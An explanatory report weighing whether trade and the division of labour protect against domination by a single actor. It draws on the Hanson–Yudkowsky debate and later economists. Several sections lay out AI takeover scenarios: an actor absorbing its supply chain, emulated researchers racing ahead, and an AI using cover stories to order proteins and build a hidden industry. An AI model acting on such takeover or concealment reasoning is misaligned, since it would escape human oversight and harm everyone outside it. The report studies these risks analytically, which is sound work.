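# Whether market economies and the division of labour protect against dominance by a single capable actor

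## The question and the economic ideas it rests on

In a market economy, people, companies and countries each produce a narrow range of things and buy the rest from one another. Some economists and AI researchers expect this division of labour to stop any single company, state or AI system from dominating everyone else, because even the strongest actor needs what the others make and gains more by buying it than by seizing it. Critics answer that this works only while the parties are roughly equal in power and change comes slowly, and that it would fail against an actor that moves fast and can supply itself.

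The debate about this question in AI goes back to Robin Hanson's *Dreams of Autarky* (1999), an economist's essay on why futurists overrate self-sufficiency, and to blog posts from late 2008 in which Hanson debated the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The posts later appeared as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Both writers drew on much older economic ideas.

### Specialists and exchange

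The division of labour is the splitting of production among specialists, who then depend on one another's output. Adam Smith (1776) gave the classic example of a pin factory in *Of the Causes of Improvement in the productive Powers of Labour*, the first book of *The Wealth of Nations*. He divided pin-making into about eighteen operations, including drawing out the wire, straightening it, cutting it, pointing it and packing the finished pins. Smith had seen a small, badly equipped workshop where ten men shared these jobs and made more than 48,000 pins a day, or 4,800 each. He estimated that an untrained man working alone could not make twenty, and perhaps not even one, so the division of labour raised output per worker at least 240-fold. Smith attributed the gain to practice, to the time saved by not switching tasks, and to machines, which he thought people were more likely to invent when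 they concentrated on one job.

Making a modern phone applies the same principle across much of the world. An iPhone has around 2,700 parts, and Apple relies on 187 suppliers in 28 countries, according to Financial Times reporting relayed by TechSpot (2025). More than 700 sites make the components, less than 5 percent of which come from the United States. Moving all of this to America would take years, and by some forecasts the resulting phone would cost as much as $3,500. Apple's *Supply Chain Innovation* reports thousands of supplier facilities in over 60 countries for the company's whole product range.

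People in such a network cooperate mostly out of self-interest. Smith writes in *Of The Division of Labor* that a person in a civilised society needs the help of "great multitudes" but has time in a whole life to befriend only a few. So people offer the butcher and the baker something in return. The gain from trade is whatever the two sides end up with beyond what each could have had alone. Smith's figures for nails illustrate its size. A blacksmith with no practice at nails makes 300 a day at most, while a boy who does nothing else makes 2,300. The blacksmith would need more than seven days to match one day of the boy's work. If they trade a day's nails for three days of smithing, the blacksmith saves over four days, and the boy gets three days of skilled work for one of his own. Here each is better at his own trade, but under the theorem of comparative advantage both sides can gain even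 when one of them is better at everything.

Autarky, the opposite arrangement, means producing everything one needs without trading. Usborne's *How to make a toaster* describes how an art student, Thomas Thwaites, tried this with a single appliance. He set out to build a copy of a £3.94 shop toaster by hand from raw materials, and managed 28 of the original's 404 parts. The work took nine months and almost £1,200, about 300 times the shop price, and the toaster ran for half a second before its element melted. Even this fell well short of autarky, since Thwaites smelted iron in other people's microwave ovens and got the nickel by melting down Canadian coins. The story is good evidence about one person with ordinary skills, but much weaker evidence about a large state or an actor with millions of tireless workers, because the difficulty of self-sufficiency depends heavily on who attempts it.

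Two actors are interdependent when each would lose something costly to replace if exchange stopped. The volume of trade can be a poor guide to that cost. A firm that sells screws to Apple might lose most of its income if Apple left, while Apple could probably buy screws elsewhere. But a chip that only one factory can make is hard to replace, even if the buyer spends little on it.

The division of labour can also exist within a single actor. Smith's ten pin-makers depended on one another, but they worked in one shop, and whoever ran the shop needed outsiders only for materials, tools and customers. A large enough organisation can divide labour very finely within itself and still need little from anyone else. Many arguments for the protective effect of trade omit this possibility, which becomes important once the workers might be copies of one AI system.

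The last of the basic ideas is the opportunity cost of war, meaning the gains from trade and production that fighting would destroy. Suppose an actor can either go on trading with a neighbour or attack it. Write *G* for the gains that war would destroy, *S* for the value of what the attacker could seize and keep, *p* for its chance of winning, and *C* for the direct cost of fighting. In purely material terms, attack pays only if

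*pS − C > G*

Suppose, for illustration, that *G* is 200 and *S* is 300. With an even chance of winning and a cost of 40, attack is worth 110, so trade is the better choice. If the attacker grows much stronger, so that its chance of winning is 95 percent and the cost is only 5, attack is worth 280 and becomes the better choice, even though trade is still worth 200. This example shows why people who agree about the benefits of trade can disagree about how much safety it provides.

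### Dominance and the actors who might achieve it

In this report, an actor is dominant if it can impose its will on all others and they cannot reverse this. A company with 90 percent of a market is not dominant in this sense, because a government can still tax it or break it up, and its customers can switch if a rival appears. A state with the world's strongest army is not dominant either if a coalition of other states could defeat it.

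The philosopher Nick Bostrom's concept of a "singleton" is close to dominance but somewhat wider. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A democratic world republic would count as a singleton, and so could a moral code that everyone came to follow and enforce. Dominance requires one actor on top and others who could not undo the arrangement if they wanted to. Bostrom noted that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral, and the same is true of a dominant actor. Even if it left everyone in peace, they would depend on its goodwill.

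The capable actor, one whose abilities are well above its rivals', could be an AI system with its own goals, or many copies of one system, which count as a single actor if they coordinate. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) estimates that by 2030 AI companies could probably run millions or billions of copies around the clock, if the systems by then use computing power as efficiently as the human brain. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, calls such a population a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a phrase quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (January 2026). In a later essay, Amodei wrote that it is likely to arrive if the scaling trends behind AI progress continue for another year or two.

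The other candidates are human organisations, either a company that keeps its best AI for itself or a state that puts AI to military use. Forethought thinks the people most likely to seize power with AI's help are leaders of the most advanced AI projects, heads of state and military officials. It also thinks a coup in one country could lead to dominance over the world if that country were far enough ahead in AI. These categories overlap in practice, since a government may take over a company, and an AI system may act through a company whose managers believe they are in charge.

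It matters a good deal whether the actor is a company, a state or an AI system. A company operates under laws it doesn't make and relies on an electricity grid run by others. A large state has its own territory, mines and army, so it starts much closer to self-sufficiency. An AI system with no robots and no legal standing needs people for nearly everything physical, at least at first.

### Three claims that often travel together

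People who say that markets protect against dominance may mean any of the following, and often more than one at once.

- **The dependence claim:** no actor can become dominant, because every actor depends on others who could withhold what it needs.
- **The catch-up claim:** an actor may pull ahead, but rivals catch up before its lead turns into dominance.
- **The preference claim:** an actor that could dominate everyone would still prefer to trade with them.

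In 2008, Hanson treated dependence and catch-up as separate issues. Hanson and Yudkowsky list factors that affect how far the best competitor in a field outruns the rest. One is interdependence, since a winner that buys its inputs from other firms passes some of its gains on to them. Another is information leaks, which let the others copy whoever is ahead. A firm can have either problem without the other. It may buy everything from outsiders but keep its methods secret, or make everything itself but have its designs leak to a rival within a month.

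The three claims are independent, since any one of them could be true while the other two are false. For example, a company might have an AI ten years ahead of any other, with no rival closing the gap, and an owner who would gladly rule the world. But its chips come from factories abroad, and the engineers who maintain its data centres would walk out if ordered to help. Dependence then prevents the owner from taking over for as long as those people and factories are irreplaceable, even though catch-up and preference offer no protection.

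Another example is a state that mines its own ore, makes its own chips and runs its factories with robots. It needs nobody, and its government wants to conquer its neighbours. Preparing the conquest would take two years, but an equally self-sufficient rival is six months behind and copies each advance, so the first state never gets far enough ahead. Trade contributes nothing to this outcome, which would be the same if the two states exchanged no goods.

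Finally, an AI system might meet all its own needs, be permanently ahead of every competitor, and be able to take whatever it liked. It might still trade, perhaps because its goals include respect for other people's property, or because willing partners would produce more for it than conquered ones. Such a system would already be dominant, and the preference claim is only about how it would use that dominance.

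Yudkowsky insisted on that distinction between having the option to dominate and using it. He argued in Hanson and Yudkowsky that properties of the technology determine whether an actor gets the option, and the actor's goals determine what happens next. He thought an AI indifferent to human welfare would easily choose to take over, and illustrated this with assumed payoffs of 10 for sharing technology and trading and 1,000 for taking over. Hanson replied that an AI which by definition sees itself in a total war will of course fight, and asked for an argument that AI would produce such a situation when other big technologies had not.

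Because any one of the claims would be enough to prevent domination, anyone who expects a takeover has to believe that all three fail together. The chance of that probably depends as much on whether the failures are related as on how likely each one is. If each claim fails in one plausible future out of ten and the failures are independent, all three fail in one future out of a thousand. But a single development might defeat more than one claim. Yudkowsky's side of the 2008 debate argued that an actor which brings more of its production in-house both needs its trading partners less and compounds its own improvements faster. If that is right, full automation would weaken dependence and catch-up at the same time, and the one-in-a-thousand figure would be far too low.

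### What reliable protection would have to do

Few people dispute that trade and specialization restrain some actors some of the time. The harder question is whether they do so reliably, meaning in the worst plausible case as well as on average.

For most economic questions, averages are good enough. If a policy raises incomes in nineteen towns and lowers them in the twentieth, people can compensate the twentieth or change the policy. Dominance is different because, by definition, the others cannot reverse it. Bostrom pointed out that a bad state today may lose out to its competitors, or its people may emigrate. He noted that neither remedy exists under a bad singleton, which he thought might be permanently stable. A small yearly risk of permanent dominance also adds up. If protection has a 1 percent chance of failing each year, the chance that it fails within fifty years is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or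 about 40 percent.

Each claim therefore has to hold in its hardest case. The dependence claim has to hold for the most self-sufficient actor that could plausibly exist, which may look nothing like today's companies. The catch-up claim has to hold for the fastest-growing lead, and the preference claim for an actor that cares little about anyone else. The long record of firms and states that needed their trading partners is weaker evidence about a future actor the more that actor differs from them.

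The word "plausible" limits this. Somebody can invent a story in which any arrangement fails, so a bare possibility proves nothing against markets in particular. A case deserves weight when someone can explain step by step how it would come about, and there is some evidence that each step could happen. People will still disagree about which cases are plausible, and this is part of the disagreement over AI.

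Planning for the worst case can also make conflict more likely. In the 2008 debate Hanson warned that total war can be a self-fulfilling prophecy. A group that expects its rivals to use a new technology for conquest will refuse to share or trade, and its rivals then have reason to do the same. Hanson wanted firms to let themselves become interdependent in the expectation that others would too. If enough firms instead prepare for an actor that trade cannot restrain, they may give up some of the interdependence that would have restrained an ordinary actor.

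## The case that going it alone is too costly for any actor

Hanson made the fullest case for the dependence claim in *Dreams of Autarky*, which he posted to a mailing list in September 1999 and revised two years later. He was writing for fellow futurists, who expected technology to transform the world within a century. He agreed with much of this, but complained that they kept imagining machines, colonies and companies that needed almost nothing from anyone else.

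### Why independence is expensive

Hanson notes that a cell makes most of what it needs, that a human body requires little more than air, water, food and some warmth, and that until a few centuries ago most people lived in small tribes that could look after themselves. People came to depend heavily on strangers only recently, as first towns, then regions, then countries specialised. Goods now reach a shop after their parts and materials have crossed the world several times. Hanson argues that specialists who work near one another improve their speciality so much faster that the gain far outweighs the cost of this transport. Human minds evolved before this specialisation, which he suspects is why people who imagine the future tend to picture something like a self-sufficient tribe.

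Hanson argues that as technology makes small groups more capable, it does the same for groups that trade, which remain far ahead. Suppose a self-sufficient village produces 1 unit per person and the trading world produces 50. If new tools multiply both by ten, the villagers are ten times richer, but each of them now forgoes 490 units by staying outside the world economy, up from 49.

If a person needs 5 units to live, however, the village couldn't have survived alone before the new tools came, and now it can. So Hanson's comparison explains why few people would choose independence, even as more people become able to choose it. He accepts that high levels of autarky are "not physically impossible", but doubts that people will find the benefits worth the costs.

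The argument is therefore about economic cost, and it is strongest for an actor that wants to be rich. A government that fears a blockade might accept making its country much poorer if outsiders could then no longer put economic pressure on it. An AI system that cared more about control than about output might make the same choice. The essay says little about such actors.

### Colonies, factories and software

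Hanson considers several technologies that futurists expected to free people from depending on others. One is the space colony, which could exchange any amount of data with Earth but import only a tiny fraction of its materials, so it would have to make nearly everything itself. He points out that a self-sufficient colony under the sea or in Antarctica would be easier to build, and that few people seemed interested.

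The engineer Eric Drexler had popularised the idea of a refrigerator-sized factory that could build almost any product, including a copy of itself, from a design file and a few chemicals. Hanson put manufacturing at about 15 percent of GDP, and the physical capital it uses at about 5 percent. Control over individual atoms would directly cheapen only that capital. If the capital became free and nothing else changed, the economy would save about a twentieth of its spending. To make the rest of manufacturing cheap, a single device would have to automate all of it, including quality control, waste handling and recovery from errors. Hanson thought this would need far better AI than existed at the time.

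These figures are good evidence that such a factory would not by itself make everyone fabulously rich, but weaker evidence about whether one actor could dominate. An actor that could make its own weapons, chips and spare parts might be very hard to restrain, even if it still bought food and haircuts from others.

Software was the other important example. Ordinary programs are cheap to copy but expensive to adapt when circumstances change, while human workers cost more but have the common sense to adapt. Companies therefore used machines for calculation and people for tasks that required general knowledge. A program that adapted like a person and cost as little as a machine would need much less outside help than any existing software. Hanson thought engineers might eventually build one by copying human brains into computers, but he found the prospects for doing it any other way "anytime soon"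 discouraging.

### What a breakaway group would need

Hanson did not think growth would stay at its present pace. He estimated how long the world economy had taken to double in each era. The table adds the equivalent yearly growth rates.

| Era | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Before farming | about 200,000 years | about 0.0003% |
| From farming to industry | about 1,000 years | about 0.07% |
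| The last century or so | about 15 years | about 4.7% |

Growth became about 200 times faster after the first transition and nearly 70 times faster after the second, so Hanson thought it reasonable to imagine another jump. But he expected growth to speed up across the whole world together. Each generation of smaller chips is harder to design, and chipmakers can keep shrinking them because a richer world pays more for the work. When regions were isolated, the smaller ones grew more slowly.

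Hanson contrasted this with a "local singularity", in which one small country or company suddenly grows strong enough to take over everything. The group would need a technology that it can keep improving at will, using only advances within that technology. Those improvements must also be enough to overpower everyone else, and they must come quickly and quietly enough that nobody stops them. Hanson wrote that the world had not yet seen such a technology.

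An actor can easily satisfy one of these conditions and miss another. A company whose AI designs better chips still has to wait for outsiders to build the factories. A company whose AI rewrites its own software might improve for a while without outside help, but better software may not be enough to defeat an army. Yudkowsky replied that a self-improving AI could satisfy all the conditions at once.

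In a 2000 exchange titled *Re: Dreams of Autarky*, Chris Hibbert told Hanson that believers in these technologies also assume somebody will achieve the breakthrough far ahead of everyone else. Hanson's argument about the cost of independence doesn't settle whether that will happen. A group could depend on the world economy for years, make a large discovery and only then break away.

When Hanson reposted the essay on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008, one reader was more worried about companies like Google than about isolated groups. These companies take in what the rest of the world produces but keep many of their own improvements private, and give up only the money they could have made by sharing them. This is a serious problem for the comparison between isolated and connected groups, because such a company gets most of the benefits of connection while its rivals get fewer. But it still needs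 suppliers, who can raise their prices or stop selling.

### From dependence to law and competition

Hanson has restated his view several times since chatbots made AI a public worry. In *AI risk, again* (2023), he wrote that if past trends continue, the world economy will probably enter another transition within the next few centuries. It would last about a decade, and afterwards output might double every few months. Dividing 15 years by the size of either earlier jump in growth gives a similar doubling time of one to three months. He thought AI was the most likely cause, partly because a fully automated factory could already double itself in a few months.

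People who run organisations usually take something for themselves at the expense of owners, suppliers and customers. Economists call these gains rents. Discussing control in the Overcoming Bias post, Hanson argued that competition keeps rents tolerable today, even though a large organisation is far more capable than any individual. He thought humans would still have a rich and growing future if rents were two or four times as high. He expected some AI ventures to suffer the equivalent of a coup, but thought each would be only a small part of the world.

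That last condition matters most, because a venture with a thousandth of world output would need about ten more doublings than everyone else just to match their combined output. Hanson added that it would have to keep its key innovation from rivals the whole time, become far smarter in nearly every important area, manage its own enormous internal coordination problems, and be an agent with its own plans. In his account of the earlier transitions, large parts of the world took off together, and no tiny part wiped out the rest. But there have been only three such transitions, counting the arrival of humans, and a region can grow along with its neighbours and still conquer them.

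Hanson's Quillette essay *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023) put the chance of a sudden AI takeover in which the AI's goals also change radically at much less than one percent. He argued, among other things, that sudden large advances, technologies that improve abilities across the board, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long are each rare. The estimate depends on how correlated these are, and an AI that found a much better way to improve itself might well produce both a sudden large advance and an improvement across the board.

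Hanson's most likely scenario in that essay is "lawful capitalism", in which many organisations supply many AIs, and both the law and their customers push them to make the AIs behave. He expects AIs to grow richer relative to everyone else, along with the people who own them or own the hardware, energy and land they need. Most people could then lose their ability to earn a living quite suddenly. He proposes that they buy insurance that pays out from a worldwide portfolio of such assets if AI takes most jobs.

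Insurance of this kind has value only if property rights survive. Hanson thinks they usually would, for the same reasons that working adults don't kill retirees and take their savings. In his view, people obey laws and norms mainly because they fear punishment and disapproval, and less out of altruism. People who start seizing property by force should also worry that this will make it easier for others to do the same to them.

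*Dreams of Autarky* describes protection through dependence. Workers could manage without retirees, so retirees must be relying on enforcement instead. Hanson concedes that any coalition might attempt a grab if it thought it had a temporary majority of force. The fear of a second grab also deters allies most when they distrust one another, so copies of a single AI system that shared goals would have much less reason to fear one.

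In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Roger Myerson (2026) warns that AI may concentrate global power in a way that undermines vital political institutions, unless people reinforce those institutions' local foundations. If he is right, the technology that makes property rights so important for ordinary people could also weaken the institutions that enforce them.

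Hanson has proposed strengthening the law with liability rules for AI that rapidly becomes powerful. Nobody could sue after human extinction, but Hanson answers that for each such disaster there would probably be many near misses, such as an AI that tries to hide its plans and fails. The first reaction reported in Bayesian Investor's blog post *Foom Liability* (2023) was that such rules would amount to a near-total ban on advanced AI.

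### How fast organisations can change

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put less weight on trade and more on how slowly institutions change. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects on society more than its capabilities will. Their example is medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks.

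They don't treat such delays as permanent, and they want researchers to ask whether computer simulations could replace some testing and whether regulators could work differently. If reforms like these succeed, AI's benefits will arrive sooner, but institutions will also do less to slow down a single capable actor.

In *AI and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones (2026) uses a model to explain the brake, comparing the economy to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. Suppose a job has ten steps that take a day each and must be done in order. If machines make nine of them instantaneous, the job still takes a day, so it goes only ten times faster. Jones thinks such weak links will slow AI's effects without preventing them. American income per head has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, and he thinks growth could exceed 5 percent if AI eventually automates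 nearly all the weak links. At 5 percent growth, output doubles in about 14 years, far longer than Hanson's few months.

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics, has an even lower near-term forecast. *Will AI Replace Workers?* (2026), which the Chinese site Huxiu published in translation, predicts that AI will be able to fully take over less than 5 percent of work in the next ten years. As a warning, Acemoglu cites Dragon NaturallySpeaking, a dictation program that reached 95 percent accuracy in 1997 but brought consumers little benefit over the next two decades because of corporate takeovers, a poor fit with the market and compatibility problems.

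These arguments are strong when applied to how long a whole society takes to absorb a technology, but they apply less easily to dominance, which doesn't require society to absorb anything. Clinical trial rules bind a company that wants to sell a drug, but not an actor that breaks into computer networks or builds weapons on its own land. Slow adoption can even help such an actor. If it learns to make good use of AI in one year while most governments and companies take ten, most of its rivals won't yet be using AI well.

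The same writers have a partial answer. They expect very capable models to remain widely available, so potential victims would have access to much the same tools, though they would still have to learn to use them in time. Kapoor and colleagues therefore call resilience, society's ability to withstand AI's harms, the most neglected defence.

They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. This is evidence about one generation of systems, and the group plans to repeat the tests as models improve. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says that his view of AI as a "normal technology" holds unless there is a discontinuity, for example through self-improving AI. This is very close to the exception Hanson described a quarter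 of a century earlier, a technology that advances without outside help.

### How the essay's forecasts have fared

Hanson predicted at the end of *Dreams of Autarky* that nearby space might stay uncolonised until transport became cheap, and that factories might improve gradually, without a revolution. So far he has been right about both. He also thought software might collectively become much smarter than people long before any single program could pass the Turing test, in which a program tries to convince someone at a distance that it is human.

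That prediction failed. In 2023 Hanson himself wrote in Quillette that the best AIs seemed to pass the test. Developers had built single models that could write code, discuss law and translate poetry, without first assembling a vast network of narrow programs that together outthought humanity. Companies then adapted these models to particular jobs.

The White House Council of Economic Advisers had about 35 people when the economist Jason Furman ran it. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of what it did then. This suggests that one general system could replace much of a team of specialists, but not all of it. The estimate is an experienced manager's judgement rather than the result of an experiment, and many former colleagues disliked an earlier version of it.

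The comparison between specialised and general systems is easier to measure in forecasting. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, and general models are only about six months behind the specialised systems. Specialisation still gives an advantage, but a small one. The specialised systems are also usually general models with added software to guide their research, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026).

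General models remove one of Hanson's reasons for expecting dependence. He had assumed that broad knowledge would stay hard to put in any one machine, so an ambitious group would have to keep hiring people who knew things it did not. A group with a capable general model can instead divide the labour internally, as Smith's pin workshop did, by giving one copy the accounts, another the contracts and a third the engineering. A commenter on the forum LessWrong worried, in *Seq Rerun Dreams of Autarky*, that a fast AI could speed up the work around it more easily by copying itself than by bringing humans up to speed, and that interdependence would not protect the people left out of it.

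However, the way companies build these models supports Hanson. They train them on text that a large part of humanity wrote and run them on chips that no country makes alone. No isolated workshop has produced a leading model. If one had, it would have weakened his case far more than a mistaken forecast about the Turing test does.

But a company may need others less to run its models than it did to build them. A company that already has a copy of the training text keeps it even if the writers object, and the chips it has already bought will run for years if it has electricity and people to maintain them. Cutting off new chips would therefore slow the company's growth long before it forced the company to shut down its existing models. The suppliers' power over the company depends on whether it runs short of what they sell before it learns to make its own.

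## The case that a fast, self-sufficient actor need not depend on trade

Yudkowsky's essay *Total Nano Domination* describes how a group might stop needing its trading partners. He published it on 27 November 2008, the day Hanson reposted *Dreams of Autarky* (both pieces appear in Hanson and Yudkowsky). Hanson had begun the debate two weeks earlier by imagining a company, UberTool, that uses its tools to build better tools, keeps the main improvements to itself, and reveals itself only when its costs are low enough to take over most industries. He asked what would make such a plan believable.

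The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build ever better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand professionals. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky looked instead at how much of its own production such a team controls.

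### Absorbing the supply chain

A team like Engelbart's writes software, but it buys chips from Intel and electricity from a utility. Yudkowsky thinks the team has to share its gains with these suppliers and can't use its own methods to make better chips or cheaper power as long as other firms make them.

Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose a company spends a tenth of its budget on work done by its own tools and the rest on chips and power. Doubling the tools' efficiency cuts total costs by only 5 percent, and ten doublings cut them by about 10 percent, which is nearly the most they can fall. If the company instead makes its own chips and power with the same tools, and each improvement reaches every stage, ten doublings cut its costs by a factor of 1,024. It can then spend the savings on looking for the next improvement. Real improvements rarely reach every stage,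 so the true difference would be smaller.

Owning the supply chain is not enough for an actor to dominate. Yudkowsky doubted that Engelbart could have taken over the world even with his own chip factory and power station, because using computers to make computers did not speed up progress enough. He borrowed a measure from nuclear physics, *k*, for the number of further improvements that each improvement leads to. A burst of progress sustains itself if *k* is above one and dies out if it is below one.

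Yudkowsky chose nanotechnology as his example because a factory that builds things atom by atom could get its parts from its surroundings. If it could also build solar cells, it would not need to buy energy. He compared sending a modern computer and a nanofactory back in time. Someone who received the computer in 1950, with its software but no knowledge of later history or science, probably could not use it to conquer the world, because making more computers takes an industry of chip factories. A nanofactory with a library of designs for fusion generators and surveillance bacteria might be enough, since it could make more nanofactories, though its owner might still fail to design and deploy new equipment fast enough.

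Yudkowsky concluded from this that races become less stable as competitors absorb their supply chains, and even less stable when they absorb their research. At present, news of a battery that is 50 percent better usually has no practical effect, because the battery is too expensive or difficult to manufacture. If every army could rebuild its equipment within minutes, the same news could cause an international crisis, even among states that had started out equal. Yudkowsky did not think such a world was bound to collapse, and noted that the Victorians would probably be surprised that people with nuclear missiles had not yet blown up the world.

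### What Yudkowsky conceded

Yudkowsky rejected a simple version of the argument, that whoever first builds a self-copying machine wins. He imagined a hundred groups trying to build one, with one succeeding a week before the rest. The nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas had calculated that some such machines could spread across the Earth in two days, but Yudkowsky didn't think this made a week's lead enough. Machines that can only copy themselves can't serve as an army, however many there are, so the first group would also need someone to design weapons or some other means of governing.

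He also pointed out that self-copying comes in degrees. A machine might make 25, 50, 90 or 99 percent of itself and still need one expensive computer chip from elsewhere. If 25 countries are racing, sharing some results and hiding others, no country suddenly becomes the only one with the technology. By the time one country has machines that build themselves from the raw materials around them, many others have machines that build themselves from prepared materials. Those countries also still have nuclear missiles, which would deter an attack with crude nanotechnology.

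Even if the technology progresses gradually, dependence on trade could end abruptly. Suppose a machine makes 99 percent of its own parts but needs a chip that only one outside factory produces. The factory's owner can stop the machine's growth as surely as if it made only half its parts, but loses that power once the machine's owner learns to make the chip. Rivals tracking the percentage might therefore see it rise steadily, while the supplier's bargaining power stays high until near the end and then collapses.

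Yudkowsky accepted that nanotechnology could rise gradually, mainly because he thought design would be difficult. He thought Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* was properly cautious except about debugging, where it assumed that a broken part fails visibly, immediately and without side effects. Programmers control every bit in a computer, yet it still takes millions of them to make computers do what people want. Even if manufacturing were free, someone would still have to do the design work, so a group would depend on outside engineers unless it could also produce its own.

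### Researchers who think 10,000 times faster

To remove this last dependence, Yudkowsky imagined that scientists learn to copy human brains into computers, as Hanson also expected. These emulated people can do research, including on how to improve emulations. Nanotechnology already exists in this scenario, so the computers are fast enough for the first emulations to think 10,000 times faster than a person.

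At 10,000 times human speed, an emulation does nearly a year of thinking in 50 minutes. If a state makes its emulations think 50 percent faster than that, and its rivals find the same improvement 50 minutes later, the leader's researchers will have had about 17 months to work in the interval and the rivals' researchers about 11. Yudkowsky suggested that the leader might use the extra half-year to find another couple of 50 percent improvements. The three improvements together would make its emulations about 3.4 times as fast as at the start.

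He also described a state with a one-day lead. In the first hour, its researchers have more than a year of working time and raise their speed to 100,000 times that of a person. In the second hour, they have about 11 years and reach a million times. Even if they got no faster after that, the remaining 22 hours would give them about 2,500 years of thinking. The state could publish its methods so that others could catch up, but it would have to trust that no rival was hiding a trick that made the rival's emulations ten times faster.

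The example depends heavily on very fast computers arriving before working emulations. Yudkowsky accepted that the first emulations would give no special advantage if they ran at a hundredth of human speed. Hanson similarly expected a fairly smooth transition if researchers learned to scan and model brains well before computers became cheap. But he thought one group could gain enormous wealth if it made the last breakthrough when running an emulation already cost far less than a human wage.

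A chemist who thinks 10,000 times faster also still has to wait for a reaction to finish, and a chip designer has to wait for the chip to be made. Yudkowsky's story includes nanofactories as well as emulations because nanofactories shorten many of these waits. He told the story to show how races change when a group supplies its own factories and researchers. He did not believe it would happen, because he expected that someone would first use such powerful computers to build an AI hostile to human interests, without understanding how it worked.

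### What a lead is worth

Simple arithmetic separates the effect of a lead from the effect of fast growth. Suppose two actors follow the same growth curve, doubling every *d* days, and one is *L* days ahead. By day *t* the leader has grown by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) and the follower by 2^((*t* − *L*)/*d*). Dividing one by the other gives

*leader ÷ follower = 2^(L/d)*

The date *t* cancels out, so the ratio of the leader's size to the follower's stays the same however long the race lasts. It depends only on how many doublings fit into the lead. The table shows this ratio.

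| Doubling time | One-day lead | One-week lead |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 1.0001 | 1.0009 |
| 1 year | 1.002 | 1.013 |
| 30 days | 1.02 | 1.18 |
| 1 week | 1.10 | 2 |
| 1 day | 2 | 128 |

Suppose one actor has a one-week lead over another that grows just as fast and makes no mistakes. If output doubles every year, the leader's output is about 1.3 percent larger, which would rarely decide a war. If output doubles every day, the leader's output is 128 times as large.

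The ratio between leader and follower widens during a race only if doubling times shrink or the leader grows faster than the follower. Yudkowsky expected doubling times to shrink once computers did the research that improves computers. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before. A follower who stays one week behind is at first 1.3 percent smaller than the leader. When the leader completes its tenth doubling, just under two years into the race, it is about ten times larger than the follower. No real system could follow this curve for long, because the curve reaches infinite size at two years.

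The other possibility is a leader that keeps its improvements private. If it doubles every nine months and its rival every twelve, and they start equal, the leader will have a twofold advantage after three years and a fourfold one after six. Trade works against this by spreading improvements, which keeps growth rates similar. But trade doesn't necessarily shorten the lead, and it may make everyone grow faster. If the whole economy began to double in days, even actors that trade on equal terms could become very unequal. The measured length of current leads in AI therefore matters as much as the pace of growth.

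### How much stays inside one group

Hanson first asked whether *Total Nano Domination* assumed very local production. He wanted to know if one team would make everything on site with little loss of efficiency, double its output in much less than a day, and soon run more emulations than all the other teams combined. Yudkowsky replied that the important factor was how much computing power each team already had, and that material production was not the focus. He guessed that a cubic metre of nanocomputers and a megawatt of electricity might be enough.

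Hanson agreed that automation would probably increase bit by bit, but saw no reason why it should make production local. Each group might automate one kind of work and ship its products to the others, as companies do now. Yudkowsky gave computers as a counterexample. They typically did their own hard calculations on general-purpose chips instead of sending them to distant specialised machines, even though sending data is very cheap. Hanson thought it unclear whether future technology would make production more or less local. Yudkowsky's comparison has weakened since, because people who use large AI models usually send their requests to specialised chips in distant data centres.

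Where an AI produces things also affects how well it can hide. Hanson argued that an AI would find it harder to build what it needs for a takeover undetected if it had to order parts from many places. Yudkowsky thought a very capable AI could invent cover stories, and might need to order only a few proteins by post, since the machinery that builds proteins in living cells can make many things, including copies of itself. Hanson was struck by how much intelligence this assumed, because a week-old machine would have to turn a few proteins into an industry more powerful than the rest of the world. Neither man had experimental evidence, but Yudkowsky's scenario requires an AI that is extremely capable before it has any industry of its own.

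Hanson's larger objection was that know-how spreads. He thought humans gained a vast lead over chimpanzees mainly because chimpanzees could not copy human innovations. Farmers and industrialists had much smaller leads because their neighbours could imitate them. He asked why AIs would not copy one another too. Yudkowsky replied that AIs with different designs would store what they learned in different forms, so an improvement to one would be useless to another. Hanson answered that commercial developers try much harder than academics to follow common standards. If AIs improve mostly by accumulating shared knowledge, he found it hard to imagine one project racing far ahead. Developers now build most leading models as neural networks of broadly similar design, which makes copying easier than Yudkowsky expected, though a company can still keep its methods secret.

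In a comment on Hanson's later post *Total Tech Wars*, Yudkowsky described three possible situations:

- **Smooth progress:** nobody can take over, even if the competitors share nothing.
- **Steep progress:** one competitor pulls ahead if they all keep their work secret, but sharing prevents it.
- **Sudden jumps:** one competitor can make a discovery that gives it the option of taking over, even after a long period of sharing.

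He thought nanotechnology would probably advance steeply and AI in sudden jumps. Hanson's hope that firms would choose to depend on one another applies best when progress is steep. If progress comes in sudden jumps, a member of a trading group could use everyone's results until the last moment and then leave.

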